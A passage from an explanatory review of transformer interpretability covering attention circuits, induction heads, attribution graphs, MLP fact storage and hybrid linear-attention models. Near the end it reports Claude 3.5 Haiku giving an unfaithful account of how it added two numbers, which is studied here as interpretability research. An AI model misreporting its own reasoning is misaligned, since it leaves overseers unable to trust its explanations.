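Dangal and Shakya also argue, less convincingly, that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict retrieval. They cite a test in which the models had to keep four facts apart and rank the right name above three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84 per cent of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 58.5 per cent. But attention fell more slowly in OPT-1.3B, so the model that kept more attention at long distances also retrieved more, as one would expect if the rate did matter. Better evidence for their claim is that both models improved at the task as the distance grew, although attention to distant tokens declined. Even this is uncertain, because the spacing between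 the facts changed along with the distance.

The question matters in practice because some systems for running language models save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV use accumulated attention scores to decide which tokens to keep. Dangal and Shakya warn that these methods may discard tokens that still matter, but they didn't test this. A rule for discarding tokens can also work well on average without explaining any particular answer well.

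Their experiments were also small. The models had between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and none had gone through the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Dangal and Shakya ran GPT-2 with ten random seeds and OPT-1.3B with five, but each of the two Llama models with only two, so the apparent harm to the larger Llama is provisional. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where a benefit would have been most interesting, an attention sink could have absorbed the boost. And because they applied the same boost to every head, an improvement in one could have cancelled out damage in another. Average attention may be a poor guide to what a model uses even if the weights of a particular head, doing a particular job, are informative.

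## Why a head attends where it does, and what it copies

Averaging over hundreds of heads hides what each one does, so some researchers study heads one at a time. For a given head and text, they ask why a position received so much weight and what the head copied from it. Different matrices determine the two answers, so researchers can study the two questions separately.

### The QK and OV circuits

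Write W_Q, W_K and W_V for the matrices that give a head's queries, keys and values, and W_O for the one that converts its output. Queries and keys affect the rest of the network only through their dot product. If x is the running vector at the current position and y the one at an earlier position, the attention score (before the division by √d) is

(W_Q x)ᵀ (W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

The scores therefore depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Similarly, what the head writes when it attends to y depends on W_O and W_V only through the product W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call these two products the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

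The worked example for "Keep this in" shows how little the separate matrices mean. Turning only the query by a quarter turn, from (1, 2) to (2, −1), moved most of the weight from "this" to "Keep". Suppose training had turned the keys by the same quarter turn. They would then be (0, −1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and the scores would be 1, 4 and 3, exactly as they were at the start. This works for any rotation R, because Rᵀ R is the identity matrix:

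(R W_Q)ᵀ (R W_K) = W_Qᵀ Rᵀ R W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

So two networks can have completely different query and key matrices and still give the same output on every text. It is pointless to ask what the seventh entry of a query stands for, because rotating the queries and keys together would mix it with the other entries without changing the output. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. This rules out some joint rotations but not all.

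In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, both circuits connect tokens directly. The QK circuit scores each pair of a current token and an earlier one, and the OV circuit gives the earlier token's effect on the logit of every possible next token. Because the OV circuit doesn't use the current token, a head that makes correct phrases more probable can also make wrong ones more probable. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more probable. It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The same head must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more probable. Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in their one-layer models. They expect other parts of larger models to mask these mistakes at least partly.

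### Induction heads

In the first layer, the key at a position depends only on the token there and perhaps on the position itself. A first-layer head can attend to "Sally" because "Sally" is a name, but not because the word before it was "Aunt". A second layer makes this possible, and Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models used it to continue repeated text, through heads they called induction heads.

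Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". In the simplest version of the mechanism, the prediction "Sally" comes about as follows:

1. At "Sally", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token, "Aunt", and adds information about it to the running vector at "Sally".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes the key at "Sally" from this running vector, so the key now reflects that "Aunt" came just before.
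3. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes its query from the current token. Its QK circuit gives a high score wherever the current token matches the token recorded in the key, so most of the weight goes to "Sally".
4. Its OV circuit copies, which raises the logit of "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys. If the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

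Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words tend to follow which is useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights supported the account too. If step 3 is right, the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should match each token with itself, and if step 4 is right, the OV circuit should map each token to itself. Matrices that do this tend to have positive eigenvalues, whereas random matrices have positive and negative ones in equal numbers. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both circuits. The test wasn't circular, because the heads had been picked for composing strongly with an earlier head, and strong composition needn't produce positive eigenvalues.

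They later corrected part of the analysis because a programming error had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the four steps are a simplification even for a two-layer network.

Induction heads also show when an attention map is informative. The induction head's own map is, because it shows the head attending to "Sally" just before the model predicts "Sally". The previous-token head's map shows only that "Sally" attends to "Aunt", not that a later head depends on this.

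Heads with this attention pattern are easy to find in newer models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) ranks the 192 heads of the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B by how much attention they give, on average, to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. On a text that keeps repeating the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", a head with a high score attended to just those tokens. But the ranking measures only where heads attend, so it can't establish that the four steps above produce the pattern.

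### Attribution graphs, and what they left out

A two-layer network without MLP layers is small enough to analyse from its matrices. For larger models, researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

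Several concepts can share one neuron, so the method replaces the MLP layers with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder computes features from the running vector and uses them to reproduce the MLP layers' output. It is trained to do this accurately while keeping few features active. The version for Haiku has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each position.

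With the substitute in place, the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as before on only half of a set of test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the substitute gets wrong, as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity times a fixed number. An attribution graph has the features as nodes and these effects as edges. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so they prune it, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

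An exact match doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the substitute model might reach the same output by different steps. To check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, which is reasonably good for single steps. Chains of many steps deserve less trust, because the effects of a change in the two models differed more with each layer.

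Freezing the attention weights made the arithmetic simple, but it also created the method's biggest gap. Given the text about Aunt Sally, Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". These edges are correct but uninformative, because they don't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" and not to some other word. The graph includes the effect of the OV circuits but takes the result of the QK circuits as given. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this could be considered a step backwards, since the older analysis of two-layer models did explain where heads attend. They write that in many cases the omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

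### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a running vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus a constant term and an error. Let x be the sum of features fᵢ with activities aᵢ, and y the sum of features gⱼ with activities bⱼ. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

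score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gⱼ) + terms with constants and errors

These terms are called QK attributions. Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K appears in the formula, so rotating the query and key matrices together doesn't change the result.

Suppose the text is about Aunt Mary Sue and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue". These are invented contributions to the score between the second "Mary" and the earlier "Sue", simplified from what Kamath and colleagues found:

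| | Key feature: "token after 'Mary'" | Key feature: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature: "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Query feature: "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The score of 5 comes from two separate matches. A single match between a blend of the two query features and a blend of the two key features would make the rows of the table proportional, so the zeros couldn't both be there. The off-diagonal terms were also weak in the real model. Its scores had other contributions too, including one from the constant term on the query side, which gave these heads a general tendency to attend to names.

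A large term in such a table doesn't necessarily explain why a head attended to a position. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a pair of features adds 3 to the score of every position, each exponential grows by the same factor, about 20, and the weights don't change. Explaining why a head attended to "Sue" therefore requires comparing its score with the scores of the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for all positions, but they have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter, so they look for them by hand.

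Researchers also need to know which heads to look at. For each edge between two features in neighbouring layers, they compute how much each head contributed, which depends on the head's attention weight and on what its OV circuit does to the source feature. This works only if there are features at every layer, because information can travel between features many layers apart through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. The drawback is that the effects of the MLP layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt at hand.

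### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

For the prediction "Sally", Kamath and colleagues traced the edges from the earlier "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and found that a small set of heads carried them. The scores of these heads combined two matches, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, they took the heads that contributed most, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the QK circuits only. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is much stronger evidence than the frozen graph, because the test removed only the features that led the heads to attend to "Sally". The name was still in the text, and the OV circuits could still have copied it.

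It is less clear what any single head contributed. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because when one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer compensates by starting to. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. So a head may have contributed to the output even if disabling it makes no difference. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) likewise describes redundant paths between heads in GPT-2, on a task where the model has to give the right one of two names.

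The first step of the induction mechanism looked slightly different from the two-layer version, in which a head attends to whatever token comes before. The heads that carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally" did so mostly because a "first name" feature in the query matched a "title preceding name" feature in the key, which is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." However, Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of their analysis, so a preference for the preceding token may also have played a part.

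Kamath and colleagues also had Haiku complete the French for "The opposite of 'small' is". They had earlier guessed that some heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". In the new analysis, they found a small group of heads that do this, and the scores of these heads depended on "opposite" features in the query. When they suppressed those features, Haiku began to produce synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible".

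In one example, Haiku was asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answered "B". The frozen graph showed only that the answer came from the "B" in the question. QK attributions also showed that "correct answer" features are active at the tokens of option B, and that the relevant heads attend to positions with these features. The heads tend somewhat to do this on any text, and more so when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B, and in some runs also added them at option A or C. They observed how the answer changed and consider the mechanism confirmed.

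But this only partly explains how Haiku identified 1945 as the year the war ended. A feature marks 1945 as correct, and that feature seems to come from a combination of features for the end of the war and for the year 1945 in that context. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace it further because most of the input from other tokens came from error nodes.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by first retrieving the banana's color and then comparing it with the color in the question, although they had expected to.

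Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature that marks a property as plausible for a thing, and "No" back to one that marks a statement as discordant. Both received their input from the "banana" token, and although the input features differed somewhat, the differences didn't explain the opposite results. The results differed because different heads carried the information, and in this case which heads attended was more informative than what they copied. In the yellow case, the information went through what the researchers call concordance heads, which attend from a color to "banana" when the two fit. Discordance heads attend to "banana" when they don't. In the QK attributions, banana and yellow together raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and banana and red did the opposite. The OV circuits then turned general information from "banana"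 into "plausible property" or "discordant statement".

In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even a single head of either kind could flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues speculate that several concordance heads each check a different aspect and that all the checks have to succeed. They compare this with a person who sees that 24 × 4 can't be 1,023,331 without working out the product.

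The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers that are five apart matched the "5" and raised the concordance heads' scores, but with "6" it raised the discordance heads' scores instead. Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model worked out the sum first. They report attention patterns and attributions for the sums but no interventions, so this evidence is weaker than for the banana example.

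In a further check that didn't rely on the dictionary of features, the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, as expected if the former respond to matches and the latter to mismatches. Still, the dictionary misses part of what the model computes, so the analysis could have missed an explicit retrieval of "yellow".

### The same heads on ordinary text

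All of these explanations come from a handful of prompts that researchers chose. A head that selects the correct answer to a multiple-choice question also processes every other text, and most text contains no such questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying what a head does across a large and varied collection of texts, and used it on Haiku. The tool shows the examples on which a head attends most strongly, along with the QK attributions for any pair of tokens and the corresponding breakdown of the OV circuit.

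One induction head works on rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main match in its QK circuit is between a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break that follows such a sound. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, so the head helps predict the end of the line after "gleam" but doesn't supply the rhyming word. Other heads match words across languages, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists. These heads still follow the four steps of induction, with features in place of tokens.

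One head in an early layer has three jobs. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". When they used principal component analysis to plot the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, the three jobs formed separate clusters. They are fairly confident that the jobs are unrelated.

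The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and the QK attributions for individual years suggested that the head simply attends from the last three digits to the "1". But when Luger and colleagues substituted one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the attention patterns or the attributions had indicated that limit. An explanation can be right for every example examined and still fail on the next, so finding its limits takes a systematic sweep.

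The head from the multiple-choice question had the opposite problem. None of the texts where it attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In each case Luger and colleagues examined, it attended to and copied content that some feature marked as relevant, such as the right label in a sentiment-classification task. The features differed from case to case, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head does one general job, and that answering multiple-choice questions is one instance of it. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description of the job precise enough to test on every example.

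Their last case is a head that attends to the item that doesn't belong. In a list of countries followed by "Europe", it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the one country outside Europe. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and place them all in one country, though one is elsewhere. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

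The head attends to the foreign city because its QK circuit gives low scores to the country's own cities. In the running vectors, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). After the query and key matrices have acted on them, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. A breakdown of the foreign city's score alone would miss this competition between positions.

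On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places were from the same region. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. A 98 per cent success rate on sentences written to test one idea is weak evidence of how much of the head's usual behaviour that idea covers.

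In one example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest term in the QK attributions paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. The position of "a" therefore held information about Zambia, although the word has no connection with either country and the attention to it looked like noise. Luger and colleagues traced this information to an earlier head, which attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and writes Zambian features at "a". This is K-composition again, as in an induction head. A heat map would shade the word "a" without showing the information about Zambia at that position.

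Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. This fits the idea that the head avoids things that belong together. With each of the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something about "Ivory Coast" beyond its not being Zambia must also have contributed. The earlier head writes the right kind of information, but Luger and colleagues don't report removing it to see whether the attention to "a" disappears.

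### Whether a head is the right unit

The three-job head shows that one head can do unrelated things. One job might also be spread over many heads, none of which makes sense alone. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs of this in an 18-layer model. They trained substitutes for an attention layer, some whose features could each use any mixture of the layer's heads and others whose features were each limited to a single head. The single-head substitutes usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and their features made less sense to the researchers. In a related experiment, treating two layers together roughly halved the number of active features.

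Jermyn and colleagues take this as evidence that attention features are spread across heads and layers, though they present their results as preliminary. A more compact description of the model doesn't necessarily match how the model is organised. Luger and colleagues also suspect that features are spread this way, but say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that looks obscure in each head and becomes clear when several heads are considered together.

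A head's computation may also have no short description. A head with 128 dimensions can combine up to 128 independent matches in a single score, and Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head uses many. Other researchers are looking for compact descriptions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into small subspaces, and found some in language models that correspond to categories of meaning. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) rewrites a head's computation as rules in which a certain pair of features in the text makes an output feature more or less likely.

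Most of the detailed case studies come from Anthropic and concern Haiku, whose weights it hasn't published, so outsiders can't repeat the interventions, though they can look for similar heads in other models. Luger and colleagues released part of their tool, and Lin and Chanin have used it to publish data on more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The public version lacks the custom text input that Luger and colleagues used to explore the odd-one-out head. For the head with three jobs, they propose a direct test as future work: finding weights for three separate heads, one for each job, and checking whether together those heads reproduce the original head's output.

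## What the rest of the network contributes to an answer

The MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, so even a complete account of every attention head would leave out most of the model. In a typical language model for code, they make up two-thirds of the parameters, according to *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024). Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and the MLP layers then do much of the processing of that information within each position.

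### What an MLP layer computes

An MLP layer goes through the same three steps at every position. It multiplies the running vector x by a matrix W₁, which expands it, typically to four times its length, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. It then filters the expanded vector by applying a simple function to each entry. One common choice, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones alone. A second matrix, W₂, projects the result back to the original length, and the network adds it to the running vector:

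MLP(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b)

where b is a list of learned constants. Each entry of the expanded vector belongs to one neuron. The neuron's row of W₁ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of W₂ is the vector it adds to the output when it is active.

The filter lets a neuron respond to a combination of ideas. Suppose the running vector has one entry for "Texas" and one for "capital", each equal to 1 if the text has mentioned that idea and 0 if not. Before the filter, a neuron with a weight of 1 on both entries and a constant of −1.5 has a value of 0.5 when both are present, −0.5 when only one is, and −1.5 when neither is. ReLU changes the negative values to 0. If the neuron's column of W₂ points towards "Austin", the neuron therefore makes "Austin" more probable when both ideas are present and otherwise does nothing. Without the filter, the two matrices would be equivalent to a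 single matrix, and "Texas" would push towards "Austin" by the same amount whether or not the text had mentioned a capital.

Once its attention weights are fixed, a head only adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, so it has no such filter on what it copies. It can still respond to combinations, as the concordance heads did with "banana" and "yellow", but only by changing where it attends.

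The MLP formula looks a lot like the attention formula, which Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). Each neuron has a key (its row of W₁) and a value (its column of W₂), and the running vector acts as the query. The MLP's keys and values are learned in training and stay the same for every text, whereas an attention head computes new ones from each text. The MLP also has no softmax, so its neurons' activations don't have to sum to a fixed total.

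### Where a model keeps its facts

Because training fixes the keys and values of an MLP layer, the layer could store facts that the text doesn't mention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the input and that the matching value holds a distribution over the tokens likely to follow that pattern. They looked for the patterns by comparing keys with training texts, and their results supported both ideas.

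A simple construction shows that even a single matrix can hold such a table. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a model by Bietti and colleagues that uses one matrix in place of an MLP layer. For every pair of tokens v and u, it adds up

log P(u follows v) × (output vector of u) × (input vector of v)ᵀ

The input vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so their dot products are close to zero. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "Barack" therefore removes nearly every term except those for "Barack", leaving the log-probability of each possible next token. Retrieving this stored information doesn't require reading any other position.

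In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trained model recalls facts from the layers that can store them. They garbled the name of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, restored the network's internal vectors one place at a time, and checked which restorations brought back the right answer. MLP layers in the middle of the network mattered a great deal at the last token of the name. The researchers could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing one of these layers.

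Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the restoration test doesn't predict which layer is best to edit, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at that spot. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that early MLP layers add many of a subject's attributes to the representation at its name, while attention heads usually extract the one needed to answer the question. Some heads encoded subject–attribute pairs in their own parameters.

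Ameisen and colleagues saw both routes when their 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at a probability of 65 per cent. On one path through MLP features, "plays" and "sport" made sports in general more probable. On another, "Michael Jordan" activated features for basketball, which made "basketball" more probable and "football" less so. Suppressing the starting point of either path greatly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path. The graph also had edges from "Michael Jordan" to the output that didn't pass through any later MLP feature. Only heads can produce such an edge between two positions, so their OV circuits must also have turned information about the person into information about the sport, and the fact doesn't have a single location in this model.

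### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some questions need two facts, the second depending on the first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from Dallas to Austin. An attention map can't show which of these happened, because the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the text.

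The attribution graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated a group that makes the names of capitals more probable. Together, the two groups activated features for the output "Austin". In the shorter one, direct edges connected "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route in the real model by pushing each group of features below zero. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" features largely alone, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "name a capital" features and hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, Haiku no longer answered with capitals.

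If Texas is an intermediate step, replacing it should change the answer in a predictable way. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. In the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to California. They also tried places that aren't U.S. states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention.

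Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results. They give most weight to the changes in Haiku's output, because their technique guarantees some of the internal effects in advance. The technique also holds attention weights at their original values, so the heads attended to the same places when Haiku answered "Sacramento" as when it answered "Austin", and only the content of the vectors changed.

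The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer. Nor does it show that Haiku handles all such questions this way. Lindsey and colleagues cite studies that found two-step recall for some questions and not for others. According to some of this work, a model can fail because it reaches the intermediate answer too late. If the "Texas" features appear only after the layers that link Texas to Austin, the network has no way to go back within the same forward pass. (A model that writes "Texas" down first can read it on the next one.)

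Heads still had to bring "Dallas" and "capital" to the last position. But in many of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, earlier positions matter only in the early layers, while the last position matters in every layer. They infer that the model often gathers what it needs early and then does much of the computation at one position. Their method may exaggerate this, because it leaves out how the heads determine where to attend.

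### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph showed parallel paths rather than the method most people learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry, and add the tens. On one path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activated a feature for "the sum is near 92". On another, which used only the last digits, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated "the sum ends in 5". Later features combined these results into 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

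The last-digit path depends on what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features, each of which is active for one combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step. Before the filter, a neuron adds up a contribution f from the first number and a contribution g from the second. Suppose it is meant to detect sums equal to 5. Whatever f and g are,

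[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The neuron would then also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which don't make 5. No single neuron can work out the sum of two numbers, but one layer can detect particular combinations and a later layer can group those with the same sum.

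Interventions mostly confirmed the separate paths. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough features did the opposite. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku output 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

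The same lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. In one academic citation, the next token was the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal was founded in 1960, so that year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Attention heads can take part in arithmetic too. Those that Kamath and colleagues studied seemed to check whether a given sum was right. But we can't learn from the attention formula that the model splits a sum into size and last digit.

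Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The explanation is plausible but apparently unfaithful, and checking its arithmetic wouldn't reveal this, because the arithmetic is correct. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation doesn't match the computation because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to compute them through a separate process. Their method could have missed a carrying step, but the interventions show that the parallel paths affected the answer.

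In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) see this use of different mechanisms side by side as a way in which language models differ from human cognition.

### How much of the computation the tracing covers

The Texas and addition cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

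A second figure measures how well the substitute features reproduce the output of the MLP layers. For Haiku, the largest set of features had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, against about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model. On an unusual prompt, the error nodes, which stand for the output the features fail to reproduce, can dominate the graph. In one test, Haiku refused a request in scrambled spelling for a program to steal passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

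Features can also be too narrow to support a general explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A graph may therefore correctly explain one prediction of "during" and still not apply to another.

### Taking most of the attention away

Researchers can also test how much the attention formula explains by building language models that use it less, or not at all. Most of the alternatives are recurrent, like the LSTMs in the 2019 tests, and keep a running summary of fixed size, called the state. Mamba is a well-known design of this type, from a family called state-space models. Another is Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix S. At each token, it computes a query q, a key k and a value v, much as an attention head does, and then updates the state and reads from it:

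S_new = α S_old (I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ  output = S_new q

Here I is the identity matrix, k has length 1, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes for each token. This version is from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026); the original has β in place of 2β.

The term vkᵀ stores a value under a key, like the table of associations above, except that the layer builds this table as it processes the text. Suppose nothing fades (α = 1, β = 0) and the first two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (3, 0) and (0, 2). The state is then a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the query (1, 0) returns the first value, (3, 0). After a third token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value (5, 5), the rows become (6, 4) and (3, 6), and the same query returns (6, 3). The first value can no longer be retrieved on its own, because a third key in a two-dimensional space can't be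 perpendicular to both of the others. Softmax attention avoids this problem by storing every key and value separately, but its memory use grows with the length of the text. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate that one layer of full multi-head attention needs 512 mebibytes and a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1.

The other term lets the layer change what it has stored. If β is close to 1 and k is (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ swaps the two columns of the state. The query that returned the first value now returns the second, as an instruction such as "swap a and c" requires. Li and Merrill (2026) explain in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that, under standard theoretical assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't carry out arbitrary sequences of ordered updates in one pass.

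Each design is strong where the other is weak, so many developers now combine them. Qwen3.5, for example, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of softmax attention, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 among released hybrids. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), one hybrid with 340 million parameters and six recurrent layers per attention layer beat the transformer baseline. At 1.3 billion parameters, a hybrid with 24 recurrent layers per attention layer did as well as one with six.

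The closest large comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues took the recipe of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. Its other results were mixed at first:

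| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, after main training | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after main training | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| General questions, after main training | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Maths, after a further stage | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after a further stage | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| General questions, after a further stage | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Retrieval from 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Retrieval from 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

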